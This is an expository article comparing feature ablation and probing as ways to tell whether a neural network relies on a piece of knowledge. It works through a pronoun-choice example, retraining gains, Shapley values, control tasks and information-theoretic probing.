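# Feature Ablation and Probing: Two Ways to Decide Which Knowledge a Neural Model Relies On

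## What it means for a model to rely on a piece of knowledge

Feature ablation and probing are two methods for finding out which knowledge a neural network relies on. A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples. It stores what it has learned in thousands or billions of numbers, and researchers can learn very little by looking at them. In feature ablation, researchers supply a piece of knowledge as an extra input and measure how much better the network then does its task. In probing, they train a second, much smaller program to read the knowledge out of the network's internal numbers. Papers cite results from both methods as evidence of what a model "relies on", but that phrase covers several different claims, and a result can support one without settling the others.

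### A pronoun or a name

Suppose a network receives a two-sentence text with a gap: "Anna Keller opened a bakery in Leeds. ___ sold it two years later." The input also specifies that the gap refers to Anna Keller, and the network has to choose between a pronoun and her name. Most writers would put "She". Does the network rely on the knowledge that the text has already mentioned Keller? Linguists call a person discourse-old if the text has already mentioned them and discourse-new if it has not. Writers mostly reserve pronouns for discourse-old people. Chen, Same and van Deemter (2021), in *What can Neural Referential Form Selectors Learn?*, gave several networks a fuller version of this task.

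The network's input is the text with its gap. The network turns each word into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sums (one common choice replaces every negative number with zero). A list of numbers that a layer produces between input and output is called a hidden state. The network computes its output from the last hidden state. Here the output is a pair of scores, one for the pronoun and one for the name, and the option with the higher score is the network's choice.

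Network designs differ in how many hidden states they keep. Li (2022) explains in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* that a recurrent network reads one word at a time and updates a running hidden state. A transformer, the design behind current language models, processes all the words together and has a hidden state for every word at every layer.

The weights usually start out random. In training, the network fills many gaps where the original author's choice is known, without any explanation of what a prior mention is. After each batch, a procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have given the author's choice a higher score.

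Prior mention is a feature, meaning a property of the input that a person could label, in this case with a yes or a no. In the research literature, "feature" can also mean a structure inside the network that corresponds to some concept, as it does in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the internals of neural networks. We keep the word for the property of the text, because whether the network contains anything that corresponds to prior mention is the question being investigated.

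### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who says that the network relies on prior mention could mean any of the following.

1. Prior mention helps predict the right answer.
2. The input contains prior mention, or enough to work it out.
3. The hidden states encode prior mention. That is, a small classifier can predict it from them better than some stated baseline, such as always guessing the commoner answer.
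4. The network uses prior mention. That is, changing this information inside the network would change the output.

Only the claim about use describes how the network produces its output. The other claims can all be true of a network that doesn't use prior mention. An example small enough to work through by hand proves this.

Suppose the last hidden state consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the gap comes after the opening sentence and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the text has already mentioned the person and 0 otherwise. The name always scores 0. The pronoun scores 1 when the first number is 1, and −1 otherwise. The second number has a weight of zero, so it doesn't affect either score. We'll call this the position network.

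Suppose a researcher tests the model on short biographies, each about a single person whom every sentence mentions once. Prior mention predicts the authors' choices well in these texts. The input contains this information because the person's name appears earlier, and the hidden state encodes it explicitly in a separate number. But if the researcher changes that number from 1 to 0 in the middle of a run, neither score changes.

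A second network, the mention network, has the same two numbers in its hidden state but computes the pronoun's score from the second one. Its output matches the position network's on all of these biographies, because a gap after the opening sentence always stands for someone the text has already mentioned. But the same edit now changes its answer from the pronoun to "Anna Keller". Researchers call this kind of edit an intervention, meaning a change made to a hidden state during a run to see how the output changes.

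Without an intervention, the difference shows only on other kinds of text. If the second sentence about the bakery introduces Tom Reyes, who bought the place, the mention network writes his name, but the position network writes a pronoun, and the reader can't tell who "he" is. Barez and colleagues point out that two real models can produce the same output for every input and still run very different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut.

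### Predictive or present, but not used

The predictive link between prior mention and pronouns is a fact about texts and the people who write them, and a linguist could establish it from annotated sentences without using a network. Chen and colleagues list other cues from the linguistic literature: writers are more likely to use a pronoun for the subject of a sentence, and for a person last mentioned nearby. *Does referent predictability affect the choice of referential form?* (2021) reports that a pronoun is also more likely when the previous mention was itself a pronoun. These cues overlap, so a network could perform well using many different combinations of them. Networks do use shortcuts like the position network's in practice. Li gives the example of models that label two sentences as contradictory because one of them contains a negation word.

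Presence in the input is weaker still. Any network that receives the whole bakery text receives the earlier mention, whether or not it uses it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can fail to use information in its input. The paper's prompts assign a word to one key, then a different word to a second key, with stretches of filler text in between, and finally ask for the first key's word. At a distance of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), the language model Qwen2.5-3B got none of 400 such questions right, even though the answer was in the input. When the prompt repeated the correct pairing nearer to the question, the model got 399 right.

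### Encoded, but not used

A network that encodes prior mention does not necessarily use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether encoding implies use with the example of verb tense. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. Classifiers trained on the networks' hidden states could still tell past from present in 78 to 83 percent of new sentences, where guessing would give 50. The classifiers did about as well on networks trained on the same amount of ordinary, mixed-tense data.

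Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the classifiers' accuracy on tense fell to between 61 and 63 percent, which is still above chance. A pronoun network built on vectors from another task could likewise inherit information about prior mention without needing it. The experiment shows that the networks didn't need tense, but they may still have responded to it. To rule that out, one would have to change the tense information inside the network and check whether the output changes.

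In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) made a change of this sort to BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. A classifier given BERT's final hidden states could tell with 85 percent accuracy whether a word begins a phrase, compared with 59 percent for always guessing the more common answer. They then removed the information that such classifiers pick up and had BERT predict words from what was left. Its accuracy went from 94.0 to 94.2 percent, so the last step of word prediction does not rely on this information, at least in the form the classifiers could find. They suggest that earlier layers may already have finished using it.

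Whether a network encodes or uses a piece of information can vary from layer to layer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision network that counts objects in an image and has a separate hidden state for each patch of the image. They copied the hidden state of one object from a two-object image into a run on a one-object image. In the middle layers, this changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, although a classifier could read the total count from such patches only poorly. In the final layers, a classifier could read the count with over 90 percent accuracy, but copying the hidden state changed nothing. Claims such as "the network encodes prior mention" and "the network uses prior mention" should therefore specify where in the network they apply. These results also show that a classifier's failure to read information well is not good evidence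 that the network doesn't use it.

A classifier can also be right when the model is wrong. Karim and colleagues trained one on Qwen2.5-3B's last hidden state, using questions on which the model had picked the wrong word. It recovered the correct word 74 percent of the time, against about 2 percent for chance. They describe the answer as encoded but not used. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give a reason to be careful with such results, and their counterexample also works for pronouns. Suppose a network always gives the name a score of 0, and gives the pronoun −1 after a prior mention and −2 otherwise. It always picks the name, so it is wrong whenever a pronoun would have been right, even though a classifier can read the prior mention from its hidden state. But information about the prior mention still reaches the output, where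 it can be recovered perfectly from the pronoun's score.

Whether this network uses prior mention depends on whether we count the score or the choice as its output, because editing the hidden state would change the score but not the choice. A claim about use should therefore also specify the output. This issue arises in practice too. Ravulapalli and Chadha compared two classifiers on 193 questions that Pythia-1.4B, a fully trained language model, had got wrong. One classifier read the final hidden state, and the other read only the model's scores for the candidate answers. They detected no advantage for the hidden state, but with about 20 training examples per answer, the comparison could easily have missed a small one.

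Researchers can also find where a model uses a piece of knowledge. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) studies a related choice, between singular and plural pronouns. It identifies attention heads (components that carry information from earlier words to the current one) that pick out the people the next pronoun would refer to and directly affect which pronoun the language model chooses.

### The two methods

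To apply feature ablation to the pronoun case, researchers train the network twice, once on the text alone and once with an extra input that marks whether the person has already been mentioned. The gain is how much better the second version performs. (Feature ablation can also mean the reverse procedure, which removes an input that the network normally has.) A gain near zero may mean that prior mention doesn't matter to the network, but it may equally mean that the network already inferred it from the text, which makes the extra input redundant. Li thinks this redundancy likely explains why attempts to build explicit linguistic knowledge into language models have brought so little improvement, since the models learn much of that knowledge in ordinary training.

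For probing, researchers train the network once and then freeze its weights. They run it on many texts, store the hidden states, label each one with the correct yes or no for prior mention, and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label. If the probe beats the baseline on unseen texts, the hidden states encode prior mention. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points to a disconnect between the probe and the network's original task, which is not used after the hidden states are stored. The probe would give the same result whatever the later layers did with the information. Barez and colleagues therefore include "the model uses this property" among the conclusions that a probe cannot support by itself.

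On the one-person biographies, neither method can distinguish the position network from the mention network. Each network already has a number that matches prior mention in every text, so the extra input improves neither network, and a probe can read prior mention perfectly from both.

Philosophers of mind have long had a similar disagreement about whether what a creature would do settles what it believes. One form of behaviourism identifies a mental state with a disposition to behave, while functionalism defines it by its causal relations to inputs, behaviour and other internal states.

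## What the gain from an added input feature measures

The gain in feature ablation compares two separately trained networks, so it measures how much the feature helps a given training method learn the task. It does not measure how much either network depends on the feature. A network can ignore every input except one feature even when adding that feature produces no gain.

### The procedure

In this section, X is the ordinary input, Z is the added feature and Y is the correct answer. In the bakery example, X is the text with its gap, plus the name of the person the gap refers to. Z is 1 if the text has already mentioned that person and 0 otherwise. Y is the author's choice between a pronoun and the name.

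1. Train a network on X and measure its accuracy on texts it has not seen.
2. Train a new network of the same design on X and Z together, and measure its accuracy on the same unseen texts.
3. Repeat both steps with several random seeds and average the results. (A seed determines the random starting weights and the order of the training examples.)
4. Repeat step 2 with a shuffled Z, so that each text gets a value that belongs to some other text.

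The gain is a simple subtraction:

gain from Z = accuracy with X and Z − accuracy with X alone

The repeats matter because two networks with identical inputs rarely end up equally accurate. If accuracy varies by a point from seed to seed, a half-point difference between two single runs is no evidence of a gain. Extra seeds don't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test texts, though. With 1,000 test gaps, an accuracy of 85 percent has a standard error of about 1.1 points, however many networks the researchers train. (The difference between two networks is usually more precise than that if both face the same texts.)

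The shuffled Z controls for everything about the extra input except its content. It has the same proportion of ones and needs the same extra weights, but it contains no information about the text. If accuracy rises as much with the shuffled Z as with the real one, the content of Z did not cause the rise. However, the shuffled values are noise that can lower accuracy, which would make the real Z look better than it is. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem by using zeros in place of the missing input.

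Training settings can also bias the comparison. In *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) choose the settings once, with every feature present, and reuse them after removing a feature. They warn that these settings may not suit the smaller input. If they don't, the network without Z would score lower than it would with settings chosen for it, and the measured gain from Z would be too large.

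Statisticians call this comparison leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO (a covariate is an input variable). Lei and colleagues introduced it in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016). They refit a model without one variable and measure how much its prediction error on new data increases. Adding Z to X involves the same two models as removing Z from the pair, so the gain is the same either way. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for such measures, also covers leave-one-covariate-in, which compares a model trained on a single feature with a model that has no features. Prior mention predicts pronouns, so it would probably do well on that test even if a network that already had the text gained nothing from it.

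### The gain depends on the other inputs

Two simple tasks show how much the gain from adding a feature depends on what else the network receives. Let A and B be independent coin flips, each 0 or 1. In the XOR ("exclusive or") task, the target Y is 1 if exactly one of A and B is 1, and 0 otherwise. In the copy task, Y equals A, and the other feature, Z, is a copy of A. The table gives the best accuracy any network could reach.

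| Inputs | XOR task (A and B) | Copy task (A and Z) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| A only | 50% | 100% |
| The other feature only | 50% | 100% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

In the XOR task, adding A first doesn't improve accuracy, because Y is 1 half the time whether A is 0 or 1. Adding B next raises accuracy from 50 to 100 percent. If a researcher adds B first, the 50-point gain comes when A is added. Pronoun choice can work the same way, since a writer may avoid "she" if the text has just mentioned another woman, and "he" if it has just mentioned another man. If both genders are equally common, neither person's gender alone predicts whether the writer will use a pronoun, but the two together do.

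In the copy task, either feature is enough, so adding the other doesn't improve the score. If a researcher starts with both and removes each one separately, each will seem worthless, although removing both lowers the score by 50 points. *iLOCO* (2025) describes the same problem for features that are strongly correlated rather than identical, where the remaining feature compensates for the missing one.

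Shapley averaging removes the dependence on order by averaging each feature's gain over every order in which the features could be added. The method comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of joint work among the participants. In the XOR task, A adds 0 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 25, and so is B's. The values always add up to the total improvement, here 50 points.

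But the copy task also gives Shapley values of 25 and 25, because A and Z each add 50 points if they come first and 0 if they come second. Shapley values therefore can't distinguish a pair of features that are both indispensable from a pair in which either could be removed without loss. The gain from adding a feature last does distinguish them, since it is 50 points in the XOR task and zero in the copy task.

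In an example from Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, a feature that adds nothing still gets Shapley credit. The outcome is the product of two independent numbers plus noise, and a third feature is an imperfect copy of one of them. The copy is useless to a model that has both numbers, but it gets credit because it helps a model that lacks the original. If its correlation with the original is 0.8, it gets about 11 percent of the total credit. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen don't regard this as an error, since the purpose of Shapley averaging is to divide shared information. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) conclude from a similar case that Shapley values are not a general test of whether a model could do without a feature.

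For a pronoun network that always receives the text, the relevant number is the gain from adding prior mention to the text. Few people would need an average that includes networks without the text. With ten features, a retraining study would also have to train 1,024 networks to compute that average, one for each possible set of inputs.

### Retraining compared with changing one network's input

A network in the copy task that receives both A and Z can reach 100 percent accuracy by using either. Replacing Z with coin flips at test time, without retraining, lowers the network's accuracy to 50 percent if it uses only Z, but has no effect if it uses only A. A network retrained without Z still reaches 100 percent, so the gain from adding Z is zero whichever feature the original network uses.

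Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, say that training with and without a feature measures "algorithm reliance", because the two models share a training algorithm. They point out that this does not measure how much either model relies on the feature. For that they define "model reliance", which is a fixed model's loss (its average error) with the feature's values scrambled, divided by its normal loss. A ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature.

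Equally good models can differ widely in how much they rely on a feature. Fisher and colleagues therefore also define model class reliance, the range from the lowest to the highest reliance among all models of a given type that predict nearly as well as a chosen reference model. In the copy task, the range runs from a drop of 0 points to a drop of 50. The ratio is undefined there because a perfect model has no loss to divide by. Fisher and colleagues used this approach to study COMPAS, a proprietary program for predicting reoffending whose workings they could not inspect. They concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors in its scores.

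*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares 26 explanation methods. Most of them alter the input to an existing model, for instance by setting a feature to zero or averaging over its possible values. Feature ablation trains separate models instead, so, as Covert and colleagues note, its predictions without the feature do not come from the original model.

Scrambling can also show that a model depends on a feature that does not improve its predictions. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, construct a model that subtracts one input from an exact copy of it, so it always predicts 0. The outcome is a random number unrelated to either input, and the model's mean squared error is 1. Scrambling one of the inputs raises the error to 3, because the two no longer cancel. This happens in trained models as well.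 In one of their simulations, a linear regression gave two nearly identical, irrelevant inputs the weights 0.36 and −0.36, and scrambling made both look important. Retraining the regression without one of them would not raise its error.

Part of the problem is that scrambling produces inputs that never occur in training, such as A = 1 with Z = 0, and the network's outputs on them are accidents of how it learned. Ewald and colleagues also discuss a conditional version, which scrambles a feature only in ways that preserve its relationship to the other inputs. In the copy task this leaves Z unchanged, so Z scores zero even if the network uses only Z. The conditional version agrees with the gain from retraining, but it no longer shows which input the network uses.

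A network trained on the text alone has no separate input for prior mention, so researchers cannot scramble it. They could delete the opening sentence, but that would also remove the bakery from the text. To isolate the feature, they would have to edit the network's hidden states.

Retraining a large language model is often too expensive, so researchers may instead add the feature to the prompt, for example as a note that the text has already mentioned Keller. The weights stay fixed, so any improvement shows how this particular model responds to that note. If the note makes no difference, the model may only have failed to connect it with the choice of pronoun. An improvement may come partly from the note's wording, which researchers can check by substituting a false or irrelevant note of the same length. A note can also help without adding new information. In the experiment by Karim and colleagues,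 repeating a pairing that was already in the prompt corrected nearly all of the model's answers.

Some models fall between these cases. The tabular foundation models that Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested make predictions from labelled examples in their input, without changing their pretrained weights. To measure LOCO, the researchers remove the feature from both the labelled examples and the test cases. This is closer to retraining than to adding a note, because the model has to work out the task again without the feature.

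### Features the network could have worked out for itself

A network that has the text already has everything it needs to work out prior mention. So what could supplying it add?

By the standard measure of information, the answer is nothing. Claude Shannon's theory measures uncertainty in bits. The result of a fair coin flip has an uncertainty, or entropy, of 1 bit, and an answer known in advance has 0. Write H(Y | X) for the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. The information that Z adds is the further reduction:

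I(Y; Z | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z)

If a fixed rule g computes Z from X, so that Z = g(X), then anyone who has X can work out Z. Learning Z therefore leaves every probability of Y given X unchanged, so H(Y | X, Z) = H(Y | X) and I(Y; Z | X) = 0. This is the case, for example, when X is a sentence and Z is a parse (a diagram of the sentence's grammatical structure) that a program computes from it.

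Suppose researchers score a network by its log loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the right answer. Ewald and colleagues explain that if the models with and without the added feature are both the best possible, the gain equals I(Y; Z | X). A perfect learner would therefore never gain from a parse computed from its own input. If a real network does gain, and the controls rule out other causes, the network had not extracted everything it could from the sentence.

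Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, adapted Shannon's theory to limited learners. They choose a family V of predictors, such as all linear functions, and define Hᵥ(Y | X) as the lowest log loss that any member of V can achieve from X. If V contains every possible predictor, this is Shannon's entropy. Hewitt and colleagues extended the theory to information beyond a baseline, and with X as the baseline it gives the quantity we need here:

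Iᵥ(Z → Y | X) = Hᵥ(Y | X) − Hᵥ(Y | X, Z)

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encrypted messages. An encrypted message is as informative as the original to a reader with unlimited computation, who could decrypt it, but nearly useless to a reader with ordinary abilities. Decryption adds no Shannon information but creates usable information, and a parse or a prior-mention label may do the same for a network on a smaller scale.

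In an example from Raskutti and colleagues, X is drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1, and Y and Z both equal X². Since X determines Z, the Shannon term is zero. A linear learner with squared error as its loss, given only X, can do no better than always predict the mean of Y, 1/3, because the curve is symmetrical and any sloped line fits it worse. Its mean squared error is 1/5 − 1/9, or about 0.089. Given Z as well, it can output Z and reduce the error to zero. A learner that can square numbers has zero error with or without Z, so adding Z gains nothing.

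The size of a gain depends on the learner as much as on the feature. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026) uses a linear model to measure how much a forecast based on a time series' past values improves when text is added, and notes that the result depends on how the text is converted into numbers.

A measured gain can also differ from the usable information, because the definition assumes the best predictor in the family and training may not find it. A large network can represent the rule that yields prior mention, so the usable information in Z may be close to zero for that family. But if the network has not learned the rule after training on 500 texts, adding Z would still help, though it might no longer help after 500,000 texts. The gain therefore depends on the network design, the amount of data and the length of training.

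Parses bring two complications. Many parsers are trained on sentences that people have labelled by hand, so a network that receives their output benefits indirectly from those labels, even though the parse is still a function of the sentence. A parse drawn by a person may not be a function of the sentence, because the person may use information that the sentence lacks. In "She saw the man with the telescope", for example, someone who has read the rest of the story may know who had the telescope, and even a perfect learner could gain from their parse.

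### What a gain of zero can mean

If adding a feature produces no gain, the feature may be irrelevant, or the network may already extract the same information from the text. The feature may also be useful only with another that is missing, such as one person's gender without the other's, or it may be encoded in a form that the network cannot use.

*When Should a Network Emit Geometry, and When Should It Detect It?* (Zhang, 2026) reports a zero gain that could have more than one cause. The network's task was to recover the walls of a building from an image of its floor plan. Zhang added a draft of the plan that another system had extracted from the same image. None of three versions of this extra input improved on a control with the content blanked out. Zhang attributes this to redundancy, since the draft is only another reading of an image the network already receives. But combining the two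 systems' outputs after prediction raised the score for walls by 7 points over the better system alone, so the draft did contain something the network had missed. Two further controls with content from the correct plan changed the score by at most 0.3 points. It is therefore at least as likely that the network failed to use the extra input.

The choice of score can also hide a gain. Suppose authors use a pronoun 90 percent of the time when the last mention was in the previous sentence and 60 percent of the time when it was further back, and the two cases are equally common. A network without this distance feature reaches its highest accuracy, 75 percent, by always choosing the pronoun. With the feature, the pronoun is still the better choice in both cases, so accuracy stays at 75 percent. But the lowest achievable log loss falls from 0.81 to 0.72 bits, because the network can give each case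 its own probability.

Further experiments can narrow the possibilities. Training on the feature alone shows whether it predicts the answer by itself. Adding other features likely to interact with it tests for a combination like XOR, and supplying it in a different format tests whether the network had trouble using the original one. If the feature helps when training texts are scarce but not when they are plentiful, the network has probably learned to derive it or a good substitute. These experiments don't show whether the network uses the feature or the substitute, because on the one-person biographies the gain is zero for both the position network and the mention network.

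### What a positive gain can mean

The simplest explanation of a positive gain is that Z contains information that X lacks. Researchers then have to check where that information came from. If annotators saw the author's pronoun while labelling the text, their labels may reveal the answer.

If Z is a function of X, its content can help only by reducing what the network has to compute. In the XOR task, for example, a classifier that draws a single straight boundary gets at most three of the four combinations of A and B right, or 75 percent. With an added feature that is 1 when A and B are both 1, the same kind of classifier reaches 100 percent, since Y equals A + B minus twice the new feature. A small network that no longer has to compute prior mention may also have capacity left for another cue, so accuracy can rise even if the original network derived prior mention perfectly.

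The gain may also have nothing to do with the content of Z. It may come from the extra weights, which are few for a single yes-or-no feature but number 150,000 for a parse supplied as 300 numbers to a layer of 500 units. Random variation in the extra input can also act as regularisation by making it harder for the network to memorise its training texts. The shuffled Z is used to detect these effects.

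Even when the content of Z causes a positive gain, the gain does not show that the network trained on text alone ignores the feature. Suppose that network infers prior mention correctly in 90 percent of texts and always bases its choice on what it inferred. Adding an exact label would correct the other 10 percent and raise accuracy, even though the network already relied on prior mention.

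## What a probe of the hidden states measures

If a network trained on text alone has learned to track prior mention, its hidden states should contain that information somewhere, and a probe can test whether they do. The probe's accuracy measures how well one kind of classifier, trained on one set of labelled examples, recovers the feature from one layer.

### The procedure

Belinkov writes f for the model under study, which maps an input x to a predicted answer ŷ, and fₗ(x) for the hidden state that f computes from x at layer l. The probe g maps fₗ(x) to ẑ, a prediction of the feature z. The original dataset Dₒ, used to train f, pairs inputs with correct answers y. The probing dataset Dₚ, used to train and test g, pairs inputs with correct feature values z. In the pronoun case, x is again the text, y is the author's choice, and z is prior mention.

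1. Freeze f, run it on the texts in Dₚ, and pair each hidden state fₗ(x) with its label z.
2. Train g on some of these pairs. Only the weights of g change.
3. Measure the accuracy of g on the remaining pairs.
4. Compare that accuracy with baselines and a ceiling, then repeat for other layers.

The simplest common choice for g is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and predicts 1 if the total is above zero.

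Belinkov writes the score as PERF(g, f, Dₒ, Dₚ) because it depends on all four. Dₚ matters more than it may seem to, because if it contains only one-person biographies, a probe for prior mention can score perfectly by detecting whether the gap comes after the opening sentence.

Belinkov asks whether a score of 87.8 is high or low and lists the comparisons that researchers have used to decide. Baselines include always guessing the most common label, probing plain word vectors, and probing the same network with random weights. For a ceiling, researchers can use the accuracy of human annotators or of a separate model trained to predict z from the text with all its weights free to change.

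A network with random weights can be a strong baseline. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed for parts of speech (45 tags such as singular noun or past-tense verb) in ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers on top of its word vectors. A linear probe scored 96.6 percent on the upper layer. When they put a recurrent network with random weights on top of the same word vectors, the probe scored 96.3 percent. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can score almost this high if its input merely identifies the word.

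### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe that recognises words can memorise a tag for each one. To find out how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence, so "bakery" might always be tagged as a verb. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed at this control task only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table gives their results, in percent, for the lower layer of ELMo.

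| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units gains 0.1 points on the real task and more than 21 on the random one, so its extra capacity goes almost entirely into memorising. Dropout, a common way to limit memorising by switching off random units during training, did not reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

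A more powerful probe can still be worth using. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3 percent and a simpler one scored 89.0. The stronger probe scored even higher on the control task, at 93.0. As Barez and colleagues note, low selectivity leaves unclear what the probe has picked up, so it does not show that the feature is missing.

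Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's upper layer than on the lower one, but 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the upper layer, so a probe there must rely more on the part-of-speech information the network encodes.

A probe's score on the control task depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy shows that the same linear probe scores 75.7 percent on the control task with the random network, 71.2 percent with the lower layer and 65.2 percent with the upper one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection to selectivity after testing a probe that works by prompting the model. That probe's control score of 74.5 percent made it seem the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested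 the opposite. Hewitt and Liang do say that a probe's performance depends on its materials as well as its own abilities. Selectivity is safest for comparing probes on the same hidden states. Between layers or models, it reflects both how much the probe can memorise and how easily it can identify the words.

Random tags for words suit features of words, but Belinkov points out that extending the idea to features of whole sentences is less clear. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to a feature that varies with position. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to success when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the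 main results beat this control by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The same control would work for prior mention. Researchers would shuffle the labels among gaps at the same position in the text. If the probe did no better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, it would probably be relying on position.

### Does the model's hidden state contain anything the text lacks?

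Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the search for a weak enough probe. They define probing as estimating the Shannon information that the hidden state R gives about the feature Z:

I(Z; R) = H(Z) − H(Z | R)

The log loss of any probe equals H(Z | R) plus a penalty for the difference between its probabilities and the true ones. The penalty is never negative, so H(Z) minus the log loss can only underestimate the information about Z in the hidden states, and the best-performing probe gives the closest estimate. For parts of speech in English, Pimentel and colleagues report that H(Z) was 3.61 bits and their probe's log loss on a multilingual version of BERT was 0.23, so the hidden states contained at least 3.38 bits. On this view there is no reason to handicap a probe. They also ask why researchers should penalise memorisation,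 given that learning a language involves memorising words.

They next argue that a perfect probe would tell us about English but nothing about BERT. The model computes its hidden states R from the text X, and processing cannot add information, so I(Z; R) is at most I(Z; X). If no two texts produce the same hidden states, the text can in principle be recovered from R. That recovery is also processing, so I(Z; X) is at most I(Z; R), and the two quantities are equal. BERT's hidden states then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and so do those of a random network that keeps every sentence distinct.

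The mathematics is right, but Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show how far real probes are from perfect. The researchers compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context. A BERT state should identify the word and add its context, so it can't contain less information than the fastText vector. Yet for parts of speech, probes did better with BERT in only five of eleven languages. In Basque, the log loss was worse with BERT (0.36 bits) than with fastText (0.29), even though the researchers had trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. The probes were partly measuring how easy the information was to extract. The researchers accept this and say that future work should define ease of extraction.

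Hewitt and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same theorem. Shannon information cannot distinguish BERT from a code that assigns every sentence its own number, so they argue that probing should not aim to estimate it. They instead measure usable information, whose definition includes the choice of probe. A linear probe then tests the specific hypothesis that a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers gives the feature. Measuring usable information seems the better answer, though "encoded" then always means "encoded in a form that this kind of probe can read".

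Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction between information in the hidden state and learning by the probe. Rearranging the terms above gives:

log loss = H(Z) − I(Z; R) + penalty

The labels fix their own entropy, H(Z), so a low loss can come either from high mutual information between the labels and the hidden states, I(Z; R), or from a small penalty, which means the probe has learned the task well. Zhu and Rudzicz also show that two controls, Hewitt and Liang's random labels and the deliberately impoverished hidden states that Pimentel and colleagues prefer, lead to nearly the same error in theory. Their experimental support is weaker than they suggest. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the criteria based on these controls was between 0.09 and 0.16. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high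 agreement because switching between accuracy and log loss within one criterion gives similar correlations (0.06 to 0.18), but all of these correlations are low.

According to *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021), how powerful a probe should be depends on what the researcher wants to know. Any probe will do for testing whether a feature is predictable from the hidden state, but the result is weak evidence about the layer. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina", because a strong enough decoder could identify objects from activity in the retina even though the retina doesn't recognise objects. To find out whether the next layer could use a feature, researchers need a probe about as powerful as that layer. Many choose a linear probe, but most layers of a language model are not linear, so a linear probe can miss information that the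 next layer can use.

### Counting the effort as well as the accuracy

Researchers can measure the effort needed to extract the labels from the hidden states, instead of limiting the probe. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, treat probing as a communication problem. A sender has the hidden states and the labels, and a receiver has only the hidden states. The effort is measured by the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels.

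In their online code, the sender transmits the first block of t₁ labels without any help from a probe, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until no labels remain:

code length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(correct label)

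The sum runs over all the later labels, and p is the probability that the latest probe gave to each. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels for prior mention. At one layer, a probe needs 100 examples before it gives every correct label a probability of 0.95. The first 100 labels take 100 bits and the other 900 take about 0.074 bits each, or about 167 bits in total. At another layer, the probe can only guess until it has seen 500 examples, after which it does as well as the first probe. Its labels take about 537 bits. Both probes end up with the same accuracy, but the feature is much easier to learn from the states at the layer with the lower total.

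Voita and Titov also use a variational code, which accounts for the probe directly by adding the bits needed to describe its weights to the bits needed to encode the labels. The two codes gave similar results.

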